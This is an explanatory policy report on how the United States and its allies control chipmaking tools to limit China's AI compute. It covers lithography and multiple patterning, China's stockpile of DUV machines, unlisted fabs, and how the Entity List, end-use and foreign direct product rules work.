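# Controlling chipmaking tools and know-how to limit a country's AI compute, and the problem of unlisted chip plants

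## What a chip plant needs, and why its tools limit a country's AI compute

Export controls on chipmaking tools are government limits on the sale of the machines, parts, services and know-how that a factory needs to make chips. The main case is the attempt since 2018 by the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to hold back advanced chipmaking in China, and artificial intelligence has become one of the chief reasons for it. Developers train and run AI models on very large numbers of specialised processors, and a country's AI compute is the total processing power it can use for this work. A country that cannot buy enough of these processors abroad may try to make its own, and controls on chipmaking tools limit how many it can make.

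The industry calls a chip factory a fab. Official texts call the machines inside it semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME.

### From wafer to AI chip

A fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across for modern chips. Engineers build circuits on it layer by layer, and most layers go through a similar round of steps. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of material, in the most demanding cases one layer of atoms at a time. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography tool then projects the image of a patterned plate, the mask, onto the resist. A developer washes part of the resist away, and an etching tool uses ionised gas to cut into the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Cleaning tools remove the residue, and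 inspection tools look for defects. An advanced chip goes through this round dozens of times. The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), a bipartisan committee, says that making a single chip takes over a hundred different pieces of equipment.

Lithography, more than any other step, determines how fine the circuit can be. The best machines China has been able to buy use deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, which shines light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nm, which is much harder to produce. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to Congress, describes how an EUV machine fires a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin. The tin turns to plasma and gives off the light, which a series of mirrors guides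 to the wafer. Each machine has over 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never shipped one to China. A fab without EUV can still draw features finer than one DUV exposure allows by exposing or etching the same layer several times, which is called multiple patterning. This takes more machine time per wafer, and every extra pass adds a risk of misalignment.

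When the last layer is done, the fab tests the wafer and a saw cuts it into separate chips for packaging. Most AI chips share their package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Making such a chip therefore requires a plant for processors (which the industry calls logic chips), a plant for memory and a packaging line, and a shortage at any of them limits how many finished chips can be made.

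### Nodes and yield

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing as a node, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The number once corresponded to a dimension on the chip but no longer measures any one feature, and companies have some freedom in what they call a process. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses the names N+1, N+2 and N+3 instead of nanometre labels for its processes beyond 14 nm, according to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026). In the same article, SMIC co-founder Xie Zhifeng claims that Chinese logic chips now perform like 7 nm and 5 nm chips. Eight months earlier, McGuire testified that China could not make anything better than 7 nm at scale. Both could be right, since Xie is talking about performance and McGuire about volume production at a given node.

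U.S. rules set the threshold for advanced logic chips at 16/14 nm. A fab counts as an advanced-node plant if it makes logic chips at or below that node, or memory chips that meet separate thresholds. These are 128 or more layers for NAND flash (the storage memory in phones and drives) and roughly 18 nm for DRAM (working memory, also used to make HBM). The House Select Committee on the CCP gives three reasons for the logic threshold: the industry moved at 16/14 nm from flat transistors to upright ones called FinFETs, which are harder to make; China had little capacity at that node; and AI processors fall on the advanced side. The DRAM rule uses measurable features, including the area of a memory cell and the number of vertical connections through each chip, which leaves less room to dispute how a chip is labeled.

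Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It matters as much as the number of wafers:

working chips per month = wafers per month × chips per wafer × yield

A plant that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with room for 60 large processors on each, makes 300,000 working processors a month at a yield of 50%, but only 150,000 at 25% (these are round numbers for illustration). Tool controls can reduce both the number of wafers and the yield. A plant with fewer tools processes fewer wafers, and a plant with worse tools loses more chips on each wafer. Worse tools may also keep the plant at an older node, where each working chip does less.

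### Why governments control the tools

Tools account for 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, by McGuire's figure, and the building accounts for 20–30%, according to Quartz. Tools are a good point of control because so few companies know how to build them. Their cost alone would not be enough, because a determined government can pay. China's main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion over three rounds.

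Five toolmakers hold 80–85% of the world market. The House Select Committee on the CCP calculated that share from their combined 2024 sales of $97.5 billion in a market of $117.1 billion. ASML makes lithography machines, with optics that only the German firm Zeiss supplies. Applied Materials, in the United States, sells most kinds of tool except lithography. Two other American companies, Lam Research and KLA, are strongest in etching, deposition and cleaning, and in inspection and measurement, respectively. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Lam across much of its range and also makes the machines that coat and develop photoresist. In an older estimate, the research firm SemiAnalysis put lithography at only about 22% of spending on wafer-processing tools, although it gets most of the public attention. The rest goes on steps where the American companies and Tokyo Electron are strong, which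 is why the United States has leverage over chipmaking even though it makes no leading lithography machines.

Chinese toolmakers are growing from a low base. In 2023 they had 14% of their home market and 3.2% of the world's, up from 6% and 1.3% in 2020. McGuire judged in late 2025 that a fab with only Chinese tools could probably make chips no more advanced than 90 nm, a node that reached the market in 2004. Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography. As of April 2026, no Chinese equivalent of ASML's immersion machines was in volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. So Chinese chipmakers still buy abroad. In 2024 they spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers, 39% of those companies' revenue, which partly explains why the companies and their governments have been reluctant to stop the sales.

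The United States also restricts sales of the best AI chips to China. If Chinese plants could make comparable chips in quantity, American chip designers would lose sales and the ban would deny China very little. McGuire therefore treats tool controls as the foundation of the chip ban. He is not neutral, since he helped design U.S. export controls at the White House and the State Department and wants them much tighter, but his reasoning here is hard to fault. An official U.S. estimate put Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips at no more than 200,000, and one outside estimate was as high as 800,000, while American companies expected to produce and deploy over 14 million in the United States.

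Tool controls have two weaknesses. The first is that tools last for years, so a ban on new sales limits growth but leaves a country with the machines it already owns. McGuire concedes that China may be able to keep up its existing 7 nm production for the foreseeable future unless the ban extends to servicing. The second is the critics' main point, that controls push China to build its own tools. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports this argument along with the usual reply that Chinese policy already aimed at self-reliance, with a national chip plan dating from 2014. The controls may still have sped up that effort, since a Chinese fab that could freely buy from Applied Materials had less reason to try an unproven local machine. Even the House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants far broader restrictions, accepts that a ban on only some tools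 opens a market for Chinese makers of those tools.

### The controls since 2018

Governments can draw such a restriction in four ways. A country-wide control requires a licence to send a given item to anyone in a given country. A control by name applies to organisations on a list, most importantly the Entity List of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the U.S. Commerce Department that runs export controls. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item, such as making advanced chips. Controls on people restrict what individuals may do, for instance whether an American engineer may repair a machine in a Chinese advanced-node plant.

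The United States began by restricting individual companies. In 2018 it put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, the first Chinese chipmaker to lose free access to American tools, and the company nearly went out of business. In 2019 Washington persuaded the Dutch government to refuse exports of EUV machines to China, and in December 2020 it listed SMIC, though on lenient terms. The much broader rules of October 2022 covered tools for advanced production anywhere in China and barred Americans from supporting advanced-node plants. BIS tightened them in 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls, and again in December 2024, when it added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, restricted HBM and extended U.S. jurisdiction to more foreign-made tools. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from June 2026, finds no substantive update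 since then. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill: the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools, and the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts on AI chips. Congress had not yet passed the package.

Five Chinese companies come up again and again in these rules and bills:

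- SMIC is China's largest foundry (a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs) and its most advanced maker of logic chips.
- Huawei, the telecommunications company, designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and according to U.S. investigators directs a network of nominally independent fabs.
- Hua Hong is another large foundry group; its affiliate Huali is developing a 7 nm process, McGuire says.
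- YMTC is the national champion in NAND flash memory and has been on the Entity List since December 2022.
- CXMT is the national champion in DRAM and leads the Chinese effort to make HBM, yet in late 2025 it was still missing from the Entity List.

SMIC's total reported capacity is a poor measure of AI compute. The company reported capacity of about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That figure is counted in eight-inch wafers, an older size, and combines all of SMIC's nodes. A 300 mm wafer has two and a quarter times the area of an eight-inch one. Lee (2026), in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, discusses the Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that SMIC makes for Huawei. It was the most advanced chip made in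 China when it came out in late 2025, and analysts compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

### Unlisted plants and hidden plants

People who worry about "secret fabs" in China can mean unlisted plants or hidden ones. An unlisted plant is on no restriction list, although its owner, customer or process would justify listing it. The building may be in plain sight. A hidden plant is one whose existence is secret.

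Unlisted plants are a documented problem. An appendix to McGuire's testimony names companies and sites missing from the Entity List, including some Huawei-affiliated fabs across the street from fabs that BIS has listed. It also includes new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that are publicly described as 28 nm plants. McGuire says there is evidence that they are working well below 28 nm, but he does not present it. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts claim Huawei had its Ascend chips made at plants that BIS already knew about and did not list. If so, what was missing was a decision to list them, or perhaps the proof that BIS thought it needed. The House Select Committee on the CCP calls Huawei's fabs "clandestine", meaning that their ownership and control are concealed, though the *Financial Times* had published satellite images of Huawei's production line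 in May 2025.

Hidden plants are mostly hypothetical, mainly because fabs are so large. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical Intel plant is 70 feet tall, holds 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, and takes 6,000 construction workers three to five years to complete. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest describes large fabs with 40,000 square metres of cleanroom, and even a very fast build in Taiwan took about 20 months, which is a long time to hide a site of that size from satellites. Foreign toolmakers also send their own engineers into Chinese plants. McGuire doubts that China could keep its DUV machines running without ASML's servicing, and ASML would know about any plant that relied on its engineers.

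These figures describe full-scale commercial fabs. A small research line would be easier to hide but would add little to a country's compute. Hiding what happens inside a known plant is easier still. A company can buy tools for an older plant that it is allowed to equip, then move them to an advanced one. Lawmakers raised this worry when they introduced the MATCH Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The company can also leave the tools in place and run a finer process than it declared, because many of the machines that make 28 nm chips can also make 7 nm chips.

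## Choosing which tools and parts to control

Many machines can make both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, so a government that wants to limit AI chips has to decide how much other chipmaking it is willing to disrupt. A tool is a good target if it is necessary for making AI chips, few companies sell it, no other tool can do the same job, and a country that loses access would need many years to build its own. Banning it should also do little harm to plants that make other kinds of chip.

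EUV machines meet all of these tests. Most other chipmaking tools are at least hard to copy. McGuire points out that China came to dominate solar panels and batteries but is further behind in chipmaking tools than in almost any other technology. However, controlling most tools would also harm other production. DUV immersion machines are the hardest case, because both China's AI chips and the ordinary chips in cars and phones depend on them.

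### What one exposure can draw

Engineers describe the resolution of a lithography machine by its half-pitch. In a pattern of evenly spaced lines, the pitch is the distance from one line to the next, and the half-pitch is half of that. For a single exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer, and a wider cone carries finer detail. In air it cannot exceed 1. Water bends light more strongly than air does, so a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises that limit, and immersion machines reach 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the resist, the mask design and the angle of the illumination. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure, and 0.28 is about as low as a fab can comfortably go in production. With that value:

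- DUV immersion: 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm
- EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 11 nm

China has bought more of ASML's NXT:1980i than of any other immersion model. Its resolution is 38 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. That implies a k1 of about 0.27. At the theoretical limit of 0.25, the resolution would be 36 nm, so better resists and masks could improve it by at most about 2 nm.

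A half-pitch of 40 nm means one line every 80 nm. At the 7 nm node, the finest metal wires repeat about every 40 nm, and the fins (the upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors) about every 30 nm. A single DUV exposure is therefore too coarse by a factor of two or more.

### How multiple patterning reaches 7 nm

A fab can close this gap by splitting the pattern between two masks. It prints every second line, 80 nm apart, and etches those lines into a hard layer on the wafer. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the missing lines halfway between the first ones, and etches again. The finished pattern has a line every 40 nm.

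The second exposure is difficult to place accurately. Tom's Hardware reports that different NXT:1980i machines can align their patterns to within 2.5 nm. If the lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide, an error of that size leaves a gap of 17.5 nm on one side of a line and 22.5 nm on the other. The uneven gaps change how the wires behave electrically, and a larger error can join two wires.

Another method needs only one exposure to draw the lines and leaves the rest to deposition and etching tools:

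1. The fab prints ridges 80 nm apart in a temporary layer and trims each one to a width of about 20 nm.
2. A deposition tool covers the ridges with an even film, also about 20 nm thick.
3. An etching tool removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of the ridges.
4. A second etch removes the ridges themselves. Two thin walls now stand in place of each ridge, and the walls repeat every 40 nm.
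5. The fab etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below. It then uses one or more further exposures to cut the long lines into separate pieces.

Doing the deposition and etching steps twice divides the spacing by four, so a fab can start with ridges 120 nm apart and finish with fins 30 nm apart.

In multiple patterning, deposition and etching tools do work that the lithography machine cannot, which gives a government a reason to control them too. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that many of the new restrictions on etching, deposition and similar tools in the December 2024 rules are explicitly intended to make multiple patterning harder.

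The extra passes lower both output and yield. Suppose ten layers need three exposures each, where an EUV machine would need one. Each wafer then goes through the scanner 30 times for those layers instead of 10, so the same machines finish far fewer wafers. If each of the 20 extra passes ruined just 3.4% of the chips, yield would fall by half. This example is hypothetical, but industry insiders cited by the Hindustan Times in December 2026 described a similar drop, putting the yield of advanced chips made on older lithography tools at about 40%, compared with a usual 80%.

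Multiple patterning probably explains only part of that gap. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC also used only DUV machines for its first 7 nm process, which reached volume production in 2018, and it sold those chips profitably. Unlike SMIC's most advanced plant, TSMC could buy any American etching or inspection tool. Making chips more advanced than 7 nm is harder still. The House Select Committee on the CCP says ASML's best immersion machines can make 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm chips, though probably at lower yields. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

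### Which tools are hardest to replace

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has calculated each country's share of world sales for each type of tool, using revenue that toolmakers reported to the research firm TechInsights.

| Type of tool | Main foreign suppliers, 2024 | Chinese share, 2024 | Chinese gain since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | near zero | negligible |
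| Atomic layer deposition | not given | under 1% | none |
| Chemical vapour deposition | United States 78% | 7% | 6 points |
| Physical vapour deposition | United States 86% | 10% | 9 points |
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29% | 11% | 9 points |
| Polishing (CMP) | United States 60% | about 11% (2023) | 8 points |
| Dry stripping of resist | Japan 35% | 35% | 17 points |

Lithography ranks first by a wide margin. Inspection and measurement tools, which the table leaves out, probably rank second. Fuller (2023, *Tech War or Phony War?*) explains that these machines directly affect yield, so fabs are wary of trying ones from new suppliers. KLA also improves its machines with data from the advanced fabs that use them, which a company without such customers cannot do. Fuller found Chinese companies selling tools for simple jobs, such as checking wafers before production starts, so McGuire's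 claim that the five big toolmakers hold the whole world market in this category is slightly too strong.

Atomic layer deposition tools and the most precise etching tools rank next. Fabs need them for multiple patterning, and Chinese companies sell almost no atomic layer deposition tools. Physical vapour deposition and polishing tools are weaker targets because the Chinese companies Naura and Hwatsing already sell them to the same fabs. A ban on stripping tools would achieve very little because E-Town, a Chinese state-backed firm, bought the leading supplier, US-based Mattson, in 2016.

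Sales are an imperfect guide to this ranking because, as CSET warns, market share lags behind technical progress and does not show what a company can build.

### Where to draw the line

The narrowest option is to control only tools that are useful just for making advanced chips. The United States controls sales of over three dozen such types of tools and parts to anywhere in China. Plants in China that make 28 nm or older chips can still buy what they need, and toolmakers keep most of their Chinese sales.

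Such a rule has to define an advanced tool by technical parameters, and the House Select Committee on the CCP says companies can try to design around them. Fuller reports an allegation that industry insiders wrote some of the October 2022 parameters so that no existing machine met them, and he says the original rule for immersion lithography fits that description. The current lithography threshold is just above the NXT:1980i, which can make 7 nm chips. After the Dutch government restricted the three better models in late 2023, Chinese orders for the two newest of them fell to zero by 2024, while orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled.

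A wider control would include node-agnostic tools, which can make both older and advanced chips. BIS already lists the ones it considers chokepoints under classes 3B993 and 3B994 of its export rules. These classes cover ion implanters and tools for etching, deposition, heat treatment, cleaning, inspection and lithography, including the NXT:1980i. BIS currently restricts these tools only for certain plants. McGuire and the House Select Committee on the CCP want to extend the restriction to all of China.

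This would stop a fab from ordering tools for 28 nm and then using them for 7 nm. CSIS quotes SemiAnalysis, which accused SMIC of doing that and lying to its suppliers. The accusation came from a single research firm, but CSIS thinks the U.S. government took it somewhat seriously, because BIS later told exporters to check for eight new warning signs.

The drawback of this option is the damage to 28 nm production. According to the Hindustan Times, China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into consumer electronics and cars. Existing plants could keep running, but they could not expand without new DUV machines, and supplies would tighten. Production of older memory chips would suffer too, at a time when buyers are counting on new Chinese plants to bring down high prices. Chipmakers elsewhere could eventually build the missing capacity, but a new fab takes years, and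 carmakers would face a shortage in the meantime.

The broadest proposal covers every tool that can process 300 mm wafers. Advanced fabs use only this size, so the House Select Committee on the CCP considers the rule virtually impossible to design around. Exporters would only have to know what size of wafer a tool can process, which would avoid disputes over what node it is for. The committee would also control the tools on the 3B993 list, because some of them do not process 300 mm wafers.

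Most fabs at 90 nm and below use 300 mm wafers, so the 300 mm rule would also stop the growth of much chip production unrelated to AI. Its supporters want that. McGuire cites a projection that China's share of the world's mature chips will rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027, and he sees the resulting dependence as a separate danger. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also run 300 mm plants in China and would need exemptions. The rule is too broad if the only aim is to limit AI compute. A country-wide ban on immersion machines and on the inspection, etching and deposition tools that multiple patterning requires would have most of the same effect on AI chips, while sparing many plants between 90 nm and 65 nm that can use dry lithography.

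A government can also control the parts that go into tools, and optics are the clearest example. ASML said in its 2024 annual report that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not supply optics for a prolonged period. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese toolmakers, which lack optics of this quality, are looking for less efficient workarounds. Other important parts include vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators, gas-delivery units and the precision stages that move the wafer.

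Controls on parts mainly affect Chinese toolmakers, while controls on finished tools affect chipmakers. Parts controls would do less immediate harm to a 28 nm plant, as long as it could still get spare parts for its existing machines. But parts are harder to list. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, and McGuire notes that many tools can take competing parts from several suppliers. If only American companies stop selling a pump, a Chinese toolmaker can buy a Japanese one. The committee recommends that BIS ask the industry which parts matter most, and does not offer its own list.

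### China's stock of immersion machines

While governments argued about the NXT:1980i, Chinese fabs bought it in large numbers. China's share of ASML's worldwide immersion machine sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, according to figures the House Select Committee on the CCP compiled from ASML's data.

Published counts of China's DUV machines differ widely, mostly because they count different things:

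- About 340. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a group in Washington, estimates that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 machines from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, of which 270 were NXT:1980i. Its count covers only immersion machines and leaves out foreign-owned plants in China. The Hindustan Times also reports at least 340, and calls them simply "DUV machines".
- About 250 in a single year. ASML sold 418 lithography systems of all kinds in 2024, and 59% went to China. That comes to roughly 247, but it includes dry machines, which cannot draw such fine features.
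- About 1,400. ASML's manager for China gave this total in 2023 for lithography and measurement machines together, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023).
- 600. The headline of that same article is wrong, as the magazine's own correction explains. A translator had misunderstood ASML's target for its yearly output worldwide.

If China acquired 247 lithography machines in 2024 alone, the Hindustan Times' figure of 340 must cover only immersion machines, not every DUV machine in the country. The newspaper also says the stock has more than doubled since the end of 2023, which fits CTS's estimates that China bought about 90 NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Subtracting those from 343 leaves about 164 at the end of 2023.

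The 2024 figure is well supported, because ASML sold 129 immersion machines that year and 70% of that is about 90. The 2025 figure is less certain, because Tom's Hardware could not reconstruct it from ASML's accounts. It is also unclear how many of the machines are running, and many belong to memory makers or to plants that actually make 28 nm chips.

Stockpiling explains much of this buying but not all of it. CSIS argues that long delays between rounds of rules gave Chinese companies time to stock up. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, attributed the 2023 surge to a backlog. He said that most of the machines shipped to China that year had been ordered in 2022, and that ASML could fill less than half of Chinese demand in the previous two years because customers elsewhere wanted the same machines. The backlog is a less convincing explanation for 2024 and 2025, when China took about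 70% of world supply each year. China's share of ASML's system sales then fell from 33% in 2025 to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, so a ban on new immersion machines would now come after most of the buying.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Critics who say controls speed up Chinese toolmaking can point to the industry's rising sales. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Bits&Chips' *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* gives a higher figure, with more than 40% in etching and thin-film deposition and 18% in lithography.

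The 18% is hard to reconcile with CSET's finding that Chinese companies have almost no share of world lithography sales. It may be a share of machines sold, in which a cheap, coarse model counts as much as an expensive one. Fuller found this flaw in a bank's 2023 report that Chinese toolmakers had won almost half of domestic orders. The bank had counted the machines instead of adding up their value, and its data included few orders from the more advanced fabs.

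China's chip toolmakers are growing fast. Naura, which has the broadest range, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.05 billion in the whole of 2020. AMEC, which is strongest in etching, raised its revenue by 36.6% in 2025 to 12.4 billion yuan. Both had lower profit margins than a year earlier because Chinese suppliers were undercutting one another, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. AMEC's chairman said in August 2026 that he wanted the company to cover over 60% of high-end tool categories within five years, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). More than half of the tools in one new Chinese memory plant may already be made in China, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *China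 Memory Expansion Lifts Domestic Equipment Suppliers* (2026).

SiCarrier is a newer and more ambitious company. A Shenzhen city government agency owns it, and Huawei supports it. Its subsidiaries work on etching, photoresist, optics and lithography, and it recently raised $2.8 billion by selling a quarter of one subsidiary. The agency also owns several fabs in Huawei's network, so SiCarrier has customers that can try out its machines.

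SMEE, the Shanghai company that has worked on lithography since 2002, had only 4% of world sales even of i-line machines, an old type used for coarse chip layers. Fuller wrote in 2023 that repeated announcements of a breakthrough at SMEE had never led to a machine in mass production.

The more substantial news, in July 2026, was that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun producing immersion machines with the help of specialists from SMEE and from SiCarrier's lithography subsidiary, Yuliangsheng. It planned to make five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as the first buyers, according to CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026), a Russian article that relays Reuters and The Information.

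Twenty machines would be less than a quarter of what China bought from ASML in 2024. According to *Конкурент ASML*, on the Ukrainian site bin.ua, China's new immersion machines are slower and less well built than ASML's, fabs may need many months to qualify them, and some critical parts still come from Japan. China's reported EUV prototype is much further from production. Still, the immersion machines weaken the case that only ASML and its small Japanese rival Nikon can supply this kind of tool. Because the machines depend on Japanese parts, component controls are more valuable now than when China had no such machine to build.

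The critics also worry that toolmakers would lose sales to China that help pay for the research that keeps them ahead. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and a larger share of revenue at Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a near-total ban would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk.

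Whether the companies would lose that money depends on demand elsewhere. Wennink once said that if China could not grow, customers would build the fabs somewhere else, and KLA's chief executive Rick Wallace made a similar point. ASML's recent plans support them. Even as China's share of its sales fell in 2026, the company was planning to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30% in 2027. But those plans were made during an AI boom, and lost Chinese orders would be much harder to replace in a slump.

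China was already set on self-reliance in chipmaking tools, as well as chips, before the United States first restricted a Chinese chipmaker's access to tools. Three years before that restriction, in October 2015, a roadmap for the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set targets for a domestic immersion lithography machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. General government support for the chip industry dates back to a circular issued in 2000.

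But Fuller's account of Chinese policy weakens this reply. The circulars of 2000 and 2011 gave no tax breaks to makers of chip tools. Those breaks came in August 2020, after the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List. The state chip fund spent most of its first round on fabs and turned seriously to toolmakers only in its second. So although the ambition is older than the controls, much of the effort on tools came after them.

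Government money may also matter less here than customers. Toolmakers improve their machines by seeing how they fail in working fabs, and controls make fabs more willing to tolerate those failures. CSET thinks the controls have almost certainly raised demand for Chinese tools. But the House Select Committee on the CCP argues that a partial ban is the worst choice, because it lets Chinese companies replace one tool at a time in lines where all the other tools are foreign and work well. It argues that a broad ban would force them to replace everything at once, with fewer new fabs to learn from. The committee would license exports of 300 mm tools only where a Chinese company already makes a comparable tool in quantity, so that the exports take customers away from the Chinese toolmaker.

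This is plausible, but nobody has tried it. A broad ban would also give Chinese toolmakers every new order in the country, and the fabs would still have hundreds of ASML machines to use alongside the new local tools. Fuller suggests that isolation could hold Chinese toolmakers back, since they would lose contact with the leading fabs abroad. That would slow progress at the most advanced nodes more than at 28 nm.

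It is hard to say how fast Chinese toolmaking would have grown without the controls, because there is no comparable case without them and they developed alongside China's support for its toolmakers. Each new restriction brought more support, and Chinese progress gave Washington a reason for the next restriction. Timing does not separate the effects of the two policies either. Chinese companies' share of deposition tools sold to domestic foundries rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. Nearly all of that rise came before the broad controls of October 2022, but after the listings of Huawei and SMIC had made clear to every Chinese fab that it could be listed too.

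In CSET's data to 2024, China's largest gain was 24 points, in simple equipment for testing chips, which is not a main target of the controls. Its gains in lithography and atomic layer deposition, where restrictions are tighter, were close to zero. If the controls were the main cause of China's gains, the largest gains should have been in the most restricted tools. The pattern suggests that how hard a tool is to make has mattered more than the ban. But lithography machines take so long to develop that the 2022 controls might only now be having an effect, in the machines that Aishengna has begun to build.

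## Writing the rule: by country, by named company or by end use

Once a government has chosen which machines to control, it has to define which buyers need permission. The United States does this with country-wide controls, the Entity List and end-use controls. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to machines built abroad.

All four are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes and enforces. The regulations cover everything made in the United States and some goods made elsewhere. They apply to exports, to later shipments from one foreign country to another, and to a change of user or use within a foreign country. When a sale requires a licence, the seller must apply and BIS decides under a licensing policy that can be strict or lenient, so the requirement is not in itself a ban.

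### One order under each rule

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker orders an etching machine from an American company, which builds it in California. The machine is in class 3B993, one of the node-agnostic classes. The buyer says its plant makes 28 nm chips.

The exporter first checks whether the machine is on the country-wide list. A node-agnostic machine like this one is not. If it were, the exporter would need a licence for any buyer in China, regardless of who owned the plant or what it made, and BIS would presume denial, meaning that it would refuse unless the applicant could show a good reason not to.

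The exporter then checks the buyer's name against the Entity List. Each entry sets out which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. For the main Chinese chipmakers on the list, the requirement covers every item under U.S. jurisdiction, including machines for their 28 nm production lines.

If the buyer is not listed, the end-use control may still apply. Its text is section 744.23 of the regulations, BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. What matters here is the individual building, and there are three possible outcomes:

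- The exporter knows that the building makes advanced-node chips. It needs a licence for anything it sends for use in chip production there, however ordinary the item.
- The exporter does not know whether the building makes advanced-node chips. It still needs a licence for chipmaking tools, materials, software and technology.
- The exporter knows that the building makes only older chips. It needs no licence.

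Not knowing what a plant makes therefore does not entitle an exporter to ship it a tool. The exporter can ship if it has good grounds to believe the buyer's statement about 28 nm, so the control depends heavily on what counts as good grounds.

Packaging and testing do not count as production under this control unless they change the chip's technology level, so a line that only joins processors to memory may fall outside it. Under another part of section 744.23, exporters need a licence to send any item on the U.S. control list to China for making chipmaking tools, and since December 2024 that has included making 3B993 machines.

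If the Chinese buyer later moved its etching machine to a 7 nm plant, the move would count as a new transfer and need its own licence. But the buyer itself would have to apply, and BIS has little power to make it do so.

### Machines built outside the United States

American toolmakers have moved much of their production abroad, and CSIS says they did so partly to keep selling to China without breaking the letter of U.S. law. Normally a foreign-made machine comes under U.S. jurisdiction only if more than 25% of its value is controlled American content. A company could therefore build the same etching machine in Malaysia with mostly foreign parts and sell it freely.

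The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by looking at how a product was made. In 2020 the United States used a version of it to stop TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei, because TSMC's plants relied on American tools. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), the rule of December 2024, went a step further. A foreign-made chipmaking tool can now come under U.S. jurisdiction if any of these is true:

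- The tool is the direct product of certain American technology or software.
- The factory that made it relies on major equipment that is itself a product of such technology.
- The tool contains a part, such as a chip, that came from a factory of that kind.

A machine can meet the last condition even if none of its parts came from the United States. For example, a South Korean etching machine meets it if the machine contains a controller chip that a Taiwanese plant made with an American deposition tool. BIS found American tools to be so common in chip plants that exporters must presume that any machine containing a chip meets the condition. BIS also removed the 25% threshold for these machines if they contain a chip of American origin.

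The December 2024 package added two licence requirements, since jurisdiction over an item does not create one by itself. The SME rule covers foreign-made versions of the machines on the country-wide list when they are shipped anywhere in China. The footnote 5 rule covers a much longer list of machines, including class 3B993, but only when a company marked with that footnote on the Entity List is involved in the deal. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce significantly expands controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items* (2024), BIS gave this mark to nine of the 140 organisations it added to the list at the same time and to seven existing entries. Both rules largely exempt shipments from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

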